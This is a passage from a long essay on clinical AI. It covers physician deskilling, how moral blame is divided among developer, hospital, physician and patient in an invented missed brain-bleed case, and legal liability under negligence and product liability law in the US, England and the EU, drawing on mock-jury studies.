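Even a good arrangement could gradually fail if physicians lose the skills they need to check the software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 colonoscopies that physicians performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out possible growths. The share of patients in whom physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

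The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the physicians may have been busier. The result is a serious warning but doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. The physicians were experienced, so if AI was the cause, long practice did not protect them.

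Evidence on language models is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites concerns that trainees who use a model simply to get answers will think of fewer diagnoses themselves, but many of these concerns come from opinion papers and surveys. The residents who used PULSE throughout did far better than other residents working alone, but they were scored while using the software, so the results do not show whether they learnt anything they could use without it.

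Kempt and Nagel expect little loss of skill under their rule, because physicians would still make the first diagnosis and give second opinions. This is a strong argument for having physicians judge before they see the AI's answer. The physician practises diagnosis with every patient, and no patient loses the benefit of the AI, because its answer appears before the decision is final.

Judging first is harder in a colonoscopy, where the software marks growths while the camera is moving. Physicians could instead practise on recorded examinations, marking what they see before the software's marks appear. A centre could also perform some examinations without AI, but if the software finds growths that physicians miss, some of those patients' growths could go undetected. Recorded examinations avoid that risk, but they do not let physicians practise steering the camera.

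Specialists may lose skills by relying on AI, but trainees need more protection because they may never acquire those skills. They could work without AI until they reach a set standard, then use it with feedback on where their own answers went wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest using AI to give trainees many simulated cases, including rare diseases they might otherwise wait years to see.

Whatever the method, the hospital should regularly test its physicians without AI on cases with known answers. Final decisions can stay accurate while physicians' unaided skill declines, because the software compensates. The hospital would then notice the decline only when the software failed or handled a patient badly.

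## Who is morally responsible for a joint decision?

Good procedures make errors rarer, but some patients will still come to harm, often after several people have contributed to the mistake. In an invented case, a man of 62 comes to an emergency department at night with a headache. AI software reads his head scan and reports no bleed, the physician agrees, and he goes home. The scan did show a very small bleed, which grows and leaves him disabled. Four failures contributed:

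- The developer knew from its own tests that the software missed half of very small bleeds, but published only its overall detection rate of 90%.
- The hospital had replaced its scanner without retesting the software on the new images.
- The physician looked at the software's answer before reading the scan, and overlooked a letter saying that the man took an anticoagulant.
- The man did not mention a fall two days earlier, because he saw no connection with his headache.

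Avoiding any one of these failures might have led someone to find the bleed.

"Who is responsible?" can mean who is to blame for what has happened, or who has a duty to bring about or prevent something, which is called forward-looking responsibility. The physician had a duty to look after the man from the moment he arrived, but blame arises only if somebody failed in a duty and harm followed. Who must pay compensation is a separate, legal question.

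### The conditions for blame

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, use two conditions for blame: the person was free to act otherwise, and a reasonable person could have foreseen the consequences. Someone who did not foresee a harm can therefore still be to blame if a reasonable person could have foreseen it.

The physician could have read the scan first, and the letter was in the record, so both conditions seem to hold. But control comes in degrees. Smith and colleagues describe a physician whose national guideline body has endorsed an AI system, whose hospital has bought it, whose insurer expects physicians to use it and whose patient asks for it. In theory that physician is free to refuse the system, but refusing would be hard.

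**The developer** chose to sell the software and could foresee that it would miss some bleeds, though not that it would miss this man's. If 1,000 scans include 20 bleeds and the software misses two, it will miss about 2,000 in a million scans. A physician reading one scan faces a 1 in 500 chance of such an error, while the company can be almost certain that many will occur. Smith and colleagues call the individual errors "foreseeably unforeseeable". This developer's silence is worse because it also knew which bleeds the software tended to miss.

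Sometimes the developer and the physician could both have seen the problem. Smith and colleagues discuss a model, never used on patients, that rated people with pneumonia as less likely to die if they also had asthma. In its data, patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. If a physician had relied on the model and sent such a patient home, Smith and colleagues would plausibly hold both the developer and the physician responsible, since any physician should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

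The hospital controlled the scanner and could have retested the software. A health care provider quoted in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* similarly says that if a model breaks six months after installation and the hospital wasn't monitoring it, the hospital shares responsibility for the bad prescriptions that follow.

**The regulator** decides which products hospitals can buy. It is to blame if it never asked how well the software detected small bleeds, but much less so if it asked and the company hid the answer.

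The patient controlled what he said, but he had no reason to know that a minor fall can cause a slow bleed, so he contributed to the mistake without being to blame for it. The physician did know this and could have asked him about falls.

It makes little sense to blame the software itself. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that moral responsibility requires being aware that one's actions are one's own, an awareness that software lacks. Withdrawing or retraining the software can only serve to prevent more harm. Some philosophers think that a system without a mind can still be a moral agent. Even if they are right, blaming the software as well would not excuse a company that hid the software's error rate.

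### Should the physician answer for everything?

One position leaves full responsibility with the physician. In *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) describe and reject a version of this position, the "ordinary evidence model". In this model, physicians treat an AI result like any other medical evidence, such as a laboratory test. Once trials have shown the software is accurate and regulators have approved it, the model relies on the physician's expertise and ethics to ensure that patients benefit.

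The best argument for holding the physician responsible is that somebody has to combine the scan, the letter and the patient's own account. The physician is in charge for that purpose, and catching bad advice is part of the job. Patients also then know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

Gundersen and Bærøe object that physicians do not control how developers build the software, and may be unable to judge its uncertainties and biases or explain them to a patient. Like Kempt and Nagel, Smith and colleagues worry that a physician cannot question an opaque system, which the hospital bought because it can find things physicians miss. The physician is then at fault for following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice, despite being unable to tell which is which. Smith and colleagues call this physician a "moral crumple zone", because the physician absorbs the blame and protects the company,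 much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Developers often warn users to check the output, but Smith and colleagues argue that developers can foresee that physicians will miss some errors. They add that blaming only physicians gives companies less reason to make their systems safer and gives physicians a reason to refuse systems that would help patients.

These are good reasons for the developer to share the blame. But the physician's dilemma is most severe when the physician has nothing to check the AI's answer against, as when software predicts future atrial fibrillation from a normal heart tracing. The physician in the invented case could check the answer against the scan and the letter. Smith and colleagues accept that their argument is weaker if a system is understandable, and they would still blame a physician who followed an obviously dangerous recommendation.

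### How physicians experience responsibility

Many physicians accept responsibility for decisions made with AI, even when they find the arrangement unfair. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Eleven said that responsibility stays with the physician and cannot pass to AI. Seven worried that physicians using AI might feel less responsible or leave decisions to the software. Some described relief at having an outside view but recognised that their responsibility had not changed. One would share responsibility only with a manufacturer that accepted legal responsibility for its product.

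*A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* asked who is responsible when an adverse event involves AI.

| Answer | Share of junior doctors |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 38% |
| Clinician and hospital or health district | 24% |
| Clinician and developer | 21% |
| Hospital or health district and developer | 14% |
| All three | 3% |
| Developer alone | 0% |

The clinician appears in 86% of the answers and the developer in only 38%. But most of these doctors did not think the clinician should carry the responsibility alone.

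In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable physician behind each decision. Physicians agreed, but pointed out that they would be answering for systems whose design they did not control. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a physician who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong AI advice falls on the developers. Some cardiologists in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* hesitated to take any responsibility for opaque algorithms. In that study, the suggestion to share responsibility came mostly from patients.

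AI specialists mostly place final responsibility on clinicians too. But some in *Bridging perspectives* added that this depends on developers defining what a system is for and training people to use it within those limits.

Most of these studies are small, and they report what people think about blame, not who deserves it. The trainees' worry still matters for patients because a physician who feels less responsible may check the AI's answer less carefully.

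### When a physician may rely on others

Joint work would be impossible if everybody had to check everybody else. Verdicchio and Perin therefore propose a "principle of confidence", which already applies to drivers and surgical teams. Each person may assume that the others are doing their part until there is clear evidence that they aren't, and must then act to prevent harm.

A physician could normally trust a system whose designers had tested and certified it. That trust would end if the physician used the system for something outside its certification, had concrete doubts about its reliability, or noticed that its results had become very different from usual.

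On this principle, the physician in the invented case is not to blame for the hidden error rate or the untested scanner. But the letter gave the physician a reason to look again, because it was some evidence of a bleed, though not evidence that the software had failed.

Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that the principle has a practical weakness, because physicians may notice signs of an error only if they are already checking the system's work. For opaque machine learning, they withdraw the permission to rely on the system and say the physician should reach a diagnosis independently. This is safer, but it loses much of the time AI could save.

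A system's record with similar patients is a better basis for trust than understanding how it works. A physician who knew that the software missed half of very small bleeds would have had little reason to rely on it to detect them. The developer had withheld this figure, which physicians needed to decide when to trust the software.

### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed. The invented case has no such gap, because the developer, the hospital and the physician each had some control and some knowledge. There would be a gap if all three had been careful and the software and physician had still missed the bleed. But careful physicians also miss bleeds without AI, so harms with nobody to blame are not new. It would be more worrying if AI made such harms common, or made avoidable harms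 look unavoidable.

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) report the philosopher Daniel Tigard's argument that technology creates no responsibility gap. People already hold pet owners responsible for damage the owners could not foresee or directly control. The comparison supports a duty to put things right, but doesn't show that the owner deserves blame.

Bleher and Braun prefer the term "diffusion" for cases where several people could be responsible and it is unclear which of them is. In a German hospital, the head physician is responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while the attending physician may have to answer for a bad outcome. AI adds more candidates. Verdicchio and Perin list eight possible causes of one missed diagnosis from a brain scan, including a faulty scanner, a flawed model of normal anatomy and training data that lacked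 the disease.

The danger is the bystander effect, in which nobody feels responsible enough to act. In the invented case, the hospital may have assumed that the developer had tested the software with the new scanner, while the developer assumed that hospitals did their own tests. The physician may have assumed that somebody had tested it. Bleher and Braun attribute responsibility gaps to mismanaged diffusion of responsibility. Their explanation fits this failure well, because the hospital could have prevented it by naming someone to retest the software whenever the equipment changed.

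Involving the physician more closely can make responsibility harder to trace. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) compare systems that a person can only stop, systems that leave the final choice to a person, and systems in which person and machine respond to each other repeatedly. Repeated exchanges give the person more influence and more chances to catch an error. But each reply affects the next, so it may be impossible to tell, even from a complete log, whether the physician or the AI introduced a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off is unavoidable. Even if they are right, a hospital should not choose a less safe arrangement merely because it makes blame easier to assign.

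### Taking on duties in advance

Some writers propose that people take on responsibility instead of waiting for others to assign it. The philosopher John Danaher calls this "responsibilisation", meaning that people openly accept a hard choice as theirs and live with its consequences. According to *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Lang and colleagues want the people involved in medical AI to do this together.

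In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, Wiliński and Ranisch argue that physicians can, and perhaps should, take responsibility for outcomes that were not their fault in the traditional sense, because they already have duties to the people in their care. Physicians' expertise and professional role limit what they can reasonably take on. Wiliński and Ranisch warn that without such conditions, physicians could become scapegoats.

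Taking responsibility in this way can give physicians a duty to explain what happened, help the patient and prevent it from happening again, but it cannot make them blameworthy for something they could not control. A physician could tell the man's family about the missed bleed and press the hospital to retest its software without accepting blame for the developer's silence.

Smith and colleagues want developers, physicians and hospitals to share responsibility under criteria they agree on before using a system. Physicians from outside the developer's company would examine the system, and the parties would plan how to help injured patients, perhaps through pooled insurance. If a patient were harmed, each party would answer for its own actions.

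*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS* points out that few authors say how to divide the responsibility. Smith and colleagues also leave each party's share to be decided in a review of each incident. An agreement would be more useful if it named specific duties. It could require the developer to report detection rates by size of bleed, the hospital to retest the software after replacing a scanner, and physicians to record their own reading before seeing the software's. Reviewers could then quickly see who had failed in which duty.

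### The physician as manager of a joint process

If others take on such duties, the physician becomes responsible for managing the process by which physician, patient and AI reach a decision. This responsibility includes six duties, and the physician needs help from others to carry out each one.

| The physician's duty | What the physician needs | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose when to use the AI | Freedom to refuse it without penalty | Hospital |
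| Supply the right facts | The full record and time to read it | Hospital |
| Notice when the AI does not apply | Error rates for different kinds of patient | Developer and regulator |
| Bring in the patient | Time to talk and a clear account of the AI's limits | Hospital and developer |
| Resolve disagreement | Power to overrule the AI and a colleague to consult | Hospital |
| Report errors | Someone who will investigate and correct them | Hospital, developer and regulator |

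On this account, physicians are to blame for what they do or neglect, not for every error in the software. They still cannot become administrators with no medical knowledge. Gundersen and Bærøe think that a physician who makes decisions with a patient must understand the patient's condition, have reason to trust the evidence, weigh benefits against harms, and explain all this clearly. A physician who couldn't do these things also couldn't notice when the AI did not apply to a patient.

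A manager without time, information or the power to refuse may be only a target for blame. Physicians who oversee AI need the information, skill and real choice that Funer and Wiesing describe. Chiodo and colleagues cite research that also lists the power to intervene effectively, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight.

A fatal crash in March 2018 shows what can happen when these conditions are missing. Chiodo and colleagues describe how an Uber employee supervising a self-driving test car had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but failed to identify her correctly. It warned the employee with 0.2 seconds left, about as long as a person takes to react. The employee was partly to blame, having been looking down, allegedly at a phone. But the employee bore all the criminal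 liability, even though the company had designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse and a warning could come too late.

A hospital can create a similar job without any dramatic failure. Suppose a physician has to approve 120 scans in an eight-hour shift, and reading each one independently takes five minutes. Even without a break, the physician could read only 96. By setting that workload, the hospital has in effect decided that at least 24 patients will not get an independent reading, even if its written policy requires one.

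The objection therefore limits the manager's responsibility but does not refute the account. Physicians are responsible for a duty only as far as they have the means to carry it out, and whoever withholds those means is to blame for what follows. Physicians who know they cannot check the scans should still say so. A junior physician on a night shift is less at fault for staying silent than a head of department who could change the rota.

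### Can responsibility pass to the patient?

Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, proposes a division of responsibility that would free some physicians from the final decision. The proposal, which is not current Chinese law, ties physicians' responsibility to how much control they keep, and reduces it as the AI becomes more opaque. It distinguishes four types of AI:

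- **Tool**, such as software that transcribes notes. The physician is fully responsible.
- **Advisor**, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment. The physician is responsible for the decision, and the developer for defects that a careful physician could not detect.
- **Collaborative**, which helps to shape decisions throughout a patient's care. The physician becomes a "process supervisor and explanatory guide", and a properly informed patient takes responsibility for the final choice.
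- **Autonomous**, which acts alone within limits that the patient has authorised. If it exceeds them, the developer is mainly responsible and the physician secondarily. If it stays within them and the physician has explained the risks, the patient is mainly responsible, and the developer answers in proportion to its fault.

The proposal is right that patients can be responsible for their choices, such as having an operation whose risks they understand. But accepting a known risk does not mean accepting the blame for other people's mistakes. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1% risk of death has not agreed to let the surgeon use untested equipment.

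The patient usually meets the conditions for blame less well than the physician does. Patients do not choose the software, test it or see its results for other people. A system too opaque for a physician to understand will normally be at least as opaque to the patient. Zhang's own principle therefore gives no reason to move the physician's share of responsibility to the patient.

Zhang's main example of collaborative AI, an intensive care system at Tianjin Haihe Hospital, does not fit the proposal well either. The system raises an alert and suggests a treatment, a physician confirms it, and a pump then delivers the drug. The physician can therefore still stop the treatment, while many patients in intensive care are too ill to make choices. A physician who confirms the wrong drug has approved its delivery, which goes beyond supervising a conversation.

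Patients can fairly be held responsible for telling the truth, as far as they understand why it matters, and for choosing between accurately described options. Zhang would also require physicians to check that an autonomous system suits the patient, intervene when it behaves abnormally and review its logs afterwards. These duties are sensible, but a patient's signature should not excuse a physician or developer who neglects them.

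### Who is to blame for the missed bleed?

The positions lead to different judgements of the invented case.

| Position | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The physician answers for everything | The physician is to blame for the missed bleed, including the software's error. |
| Shared responsibility (Smith and colleagues) | The developer, hospital and physician each answer for their own failure. |
| Principle of confidence (Verdicchio and Perin) | The physician should have reacted to the letter. If the software was opaque, relying on it was also a fault. |
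| Managed diffusion (Bleher and Braun) | Several people can be responsible, and nobody had settled who would retest the software. |
| Responsibilisation (Wiliński and Ranisch) | The physician can take on duties to the patient that go beyond the physician's own fault. |
| Physician as process manager | The physician answers for the letter and for reading the scan second, if there was time to do better. |
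| Four types of AI (Zhang) | If the software is an advisor, the physician and developer share responsibility. If it is collaborative and the physician explained it fully, much of the responsibility passes to the patient. |

Almost all of the positions can blame the physician for overlooking the letter, so they disagree mainly about the hidden error rate and the scanner. If the physician had read the letter and the scan carefully before seeing the software's answer, and had still missed a bleed that most specialists would miss, only the position that holds the physician responsible for everything would clearly blame the physician. If the developer had published its error rate for small bleeds and the hospital had kept it from its staff, much of the developer's blame would move to the hospital.

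On the original facts, the developer deserves the most blame, because it knew about a specific danger and kept it from the people who could have guarded against it. The hospital is to blame for not retesting the software. The physician is to blame for overlooking the letter, but less so if the hospital left no time to read it. The patient is not to blame. Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, so the developer's greater fault does not reduce the physician's.

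Some participants in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried that shared responsibility would leave patients unsure who is responsible for their care. The hospital can avoid this by naming one person to explain the mistake and arrange further help, whoever was at fault. The physician who treated the man may well be the right person, and should be able to speak to him without accepting everyone else's blame.

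## Who is legally liable when the patient is harmed?

Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to a fixed total. If the man with the missed brain bleed wins $2 million, each defendant will try to pay less by blaming the others. A developer that deserves most of the blame may still pay nothing if the man cannot obtain its test results to prove his case, or if the law where he lives gives him no claim against a software company.

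Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. Phillips (2026) writes in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that doctors, hospitals and manufacturers in England and Wales do not yet know what standard of care they will have to meet. Lawyers therefore have to apply older rules to cases involving clinical AI.

### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues a physician usually claims negligence. In both American and German law, the patient must show that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

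A physician is in breach when their conduct falls below the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a reasonably competent physician in the circumstances. A wrong choice is not necessarily a breach. In the leading English case, *Bolam* (1957), a man was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors gave him no relaxant drugs and did not restrain him. Accepted practice varied at the time, and he lost. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the resulting rule that doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that lacks one.

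American juries usually decide whether a physician acted reasonably, after hearing from experts hired by each side. German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

A strong case can still fail on causation. Overlooking the letter about the man's anticoagulant looks like a breach, but he must also show that careful work would more likely than not have spared him the harm. If a competent physician who had read the letter would probably still have missed such a small bleed and sent him home, his claim fails. He would do better to argue that the letter warranted a second scan or a night under observation.

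The hospital can be negligent too, for example if it does not retest the software after replacing the scanner. It is normally also liable for the negligence of physicians it employs. That rule does not extend easily to software because, as Berz notes, an AI system is a tool rather than an employee, and a distant company designs and controls it.

Under product liability, by contrast, the maker of a defective product has to compensate anyone the product injures, even if the maker took reasonable care. Lawyers call this strict liability. The man would need to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not what the developer knew or how carefully it worked.

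Both are difficult. Software that detects 90% of bleeds will miss some, so one missed bleed does not prove a defect. The man's better argument is that the developer failed to warn hospitals about very small bleeds, but the proof is in the company's files. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble getting information about how an AI product works. They may also struggle to propose a reasonable alternative design or to prove that the AI caused the poor outcome.

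### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

When an AI system and a physician assess the same scan, four outcomes are possible.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The physician follows it** | The patient gets the right diagnosis. A claim would need some other mistake. | The patient may suffer harm and can sue the physician, the hospital and perhaps the developer. |
| **The physician rejects it** | The patient may suffer harm, and the record shows that the physician had a correct warning. | The physician prevents the harm, so there is usually nothing to claim for. |

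The man's case belongs in the top right. Berz argues that, in English law, a physician who relies on an officially endorsed system starts from a strong legal position. That position weakens if the physician used the system outside its intended scope, ignored limits in its instructions or overlooked something about the patient. The letter would therefore matter more in court than the software's mistake. Without the letter, the physician would have a good defence and the man would have to seek redress from the hospital and developer.

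The bottom-left case, in which the physician rejects a correct warning, carries more legal risk for the physician because the patient's lawyer can point to the warning on the screen. But courts see a misleading sample of these disagreements. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, the physician who rejected the AI's warnings was wrong on 1.8 scans and right on 46.6. For every patient who could sue over a rejected warning, about 26 avoided a false diagnosis and will never appear in court. A jury that sees only the missed bleed may easily conclude that rejecting the AI's warning was reckless.

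The table also assumes that someone can tell afterwards who was right. That is usually possible with a scan but often not with a treatment. Take the 77-year-old woman and the rates of strokes and bleeds that Veltkamp and colleagues found. If she goes without the anticoagulant and has a clot stroke, there is about a 90% chance that the drug would have prevented it:

(8.60 − 0.83) / 8.60 ≈ 0.90.

But if she takes the drug and has a brain bleed, there is about an 84% chance that she would not have had it otherwise:

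(5.00 − 0.82) / 5.00 ≈ 0.84.

English courts have considered accepting this kind of proof when something more than doubles a risk, since more than half of the resulting injuries are then due to it. Berz describes one such case, about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury, but adds that judges remain reluctant to rely on statistics alone. If a court did accept the figures, the woman could prove causation whichever choice her physician had made. The outcome would then depend on whether the choice was reasonable and whether she had known the risks. Since *Montgomery*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, physicians must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. A physician who explained both risks and recorded her answer would have a good defence for either choice, whatever the software had advised.

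### Can a physician be liable for not using AI?

In 2019 the law professor Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that once machines were demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law would require their use in some fields. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) also says that the standard of care may come to include AI. This could happen through custom, official guidance, or a court's decision that not using AI was illogical.

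Custom is changing quickly. The American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 81% of surveyed physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. But the most common uses were summarising research and writing notes, so the figure does little to show that physicians customarily use AI to read scans, and it would be weak evidence against a physician who had not.

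A court can also find a common practice unreasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. American lawyers express this as a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. In the 1,000 scans, using the AI and a second physician for disagreements prevented 1.4 missed bleeds. If a missed bleed does $500,000 worth of harm on average, then

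*P* × *L* = 0.0014 × $500,000 = $700 per scan.

Software and second readings would cost far less than that, so on these invented figures, a hospital that did without them would need to justify its decision.

Berz treats the formula as an aid to thought, not as English law, and gives two reasons why it does not settle the matter. First, a physician often cannot know *P*, because the developer has not disclosed enough about the software or its data. Second, a good average can hide worse results for patients who are underrepresented in the training data, such as racial minorities or people with rare conditions. The lack of data is a strong defence for an individual physician but a weaker one for a large hospital, which could test the software on its own scans.

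She also argues that a patient would have to show that the AI was better than this doctor in this particular case. That is harder to accept because, as she explains herself, courts compare a physician with a reasonably competent one, partly to avoid measuring each defendant's skill. An exceptionally good radiologist might have reason to do without the software, but a poor one could hardly use the same argument.

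Berz's own proposal is that a duty to use AI should arise only when three conditions hold:

- A regulator has approved the device.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the English health service, has endorsed it.
- The developer has disclosed what the system is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly.

Once NICE had endorsed a system, a physician who did not use it would have to explain why. Good reasons would include the system being unavailable, the patient differing materially from those it was designed for, or the patient refusing. General unease about AI would not be enough. This is a sensible division of work, since NICE can evaluate software far better than a physician on a night shift can. Its weakness is that endorsement could take years, and until then patients would have no claim over a physician's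 failure to use a tool that everyone knows is better.

### How a court would treat a departure from the advice

A physician can have a duty to use an AI system without having a duty to obey it. Berz adds the condition that the physician must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made its recommendation. A risk score of 0.72 is not enough by itself, and the display should also show which facts about the patient produced the score, how uncertain the score is and whether the patient falls outside the training data. If the system meets all the conditions, physicians may still depart from its advice, but only for a reason that concerns the patient or a known limitation of the tool.

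English courts already treat guidelines in much this way. Following NICE guidance is strong evidence of reasonable care unless the guidance is clearly flawed, and a physician who departs from an established protocol has to explain why. If an AI's tailored advice differs from the guideline, the physician will depart from one or the other. The lawyers Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that the law's preference for standard care could discourage physicians from following tailored advice, even when it is better.

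### What mock jurors decided

Because real verdicts are so rare, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing a sign of lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants read about AI. The table combines figures from the study and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

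| What participants read about the brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and participants saw its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. In the brain bleed case, a correct AI warning raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist lowered that share by only about 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance with roughly 260 people in each group. A radiologist who thinks only about lawsuits should therefore agree with the AI whenever it flags an abnormality.

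Error rates weakened the case against the radiologist. Brown University quotes Bernstein as explaining that people tend to think of AI as "magic" until somebody tells them how often it is wrong. However, it matters which error rate the jury hears. In the 1,000 invented scans, 49 of the AI's 67 alarms (73%) were false, but only 2 of the 933 scans it cleared (0.2%) contained a bleed. A radiologist who rejected an alarm should want the jury to hear the 73%, while the 0.2% shows that trusting an all-clear was reasonable. Jurors would not learn from either figure that this developer's software missed half of very small bleeds.

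Whether a radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result also affected the verdict. In a March 2026 study by the same research group in *Nature Health*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. If the two groups were equally large, the true difference is probably between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

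The second reading need not take long. A radiologist who reads all 1,000 scans unaided and looks again only at those the AI has flagged does 67 extra readings, which take less than six hours at five minutes each. But more than half of the mock jurors still found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan twice, so a second reading does not reliably protect the radiologist. The researchers also warn that radiologists who fear disagreeing with AI will order more follow-up tests, which patients must undergo and everyone pays for.

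Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. The study repeats *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used 2,000 American adults, and adds German participants. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

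| Dose the patient received | The AI's advice | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' ratings, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

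Among the American participants, the AI's support for a decision raised its rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received, and a standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whatever the AI had advised. Participants found it least defensible to reject AI advice that matched standard care. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly, so Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage tailored treatment.

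The evidence supports a cautious version of that conclusion. The equivalence test could rule out only fairly large differences, of half a standard deviation or more. For the American public that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point gap in ratings between physicians who accepted standard advice and those who rejected it. The confidence interval, from −0.14 to 0.41, is more informative and shows that any penalty for accepting nonstandard advice was probably small. Every average was also above the middle of the scale, so participants on the whole found even the lowest-rated decision fairly reasonable.

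None of these experiments reproduced a trial, with days of testimony from opposing experts, and Tacconelli and colleagues tested only one cancer case. The 248 German physicians came from academic hospitals and may have less specialist and courtroom experience than the experts German courts appoint. The results are therefore more useful for identifying which facts influence people's judgments than for estimating how often physicians would lose in court.

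### The law in December 2026

**United States.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided that it does not analyse medical images and that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that reads head scans is therefore a device, but one that matches the woman's record to a guideline and displays the relevant passage may not be. This classification affects what evidence exists when something goes wrong, because software outside the definition can reach hospitals without FDA review. It does not determine who pays, since malpractice is mostly a matter of state law.

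State courts have barely begun to consider developers' liability. One wrongful death case, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Developers elsewhere will probably adopt similar clauses. But the ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and such a clause is a weak defense against a claim that the developer concealed a known fault. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do.

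In England and Wales, strict product liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that issues non-binding statements on how the law applies to new technology, took a similar view in its 2026 consultation draft. As Phillips summarises it, the Act covers AI inside a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not AI sold on its own. Oddly, the man might therefore have a strict liability claim if the software had come built into the scanner, but would probably have to prove negligence if the hospital had bought it separately. Phillips adds that the position is not fully settled and that the Law Commission plans to review it.

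**European Union.** A revised Product Liability Directive removes this oddity by counting software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The older rules apply until then and will continue to govern most software already on sale. Berz notes that a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI, the AI Liability Directive, has been withdrawn.

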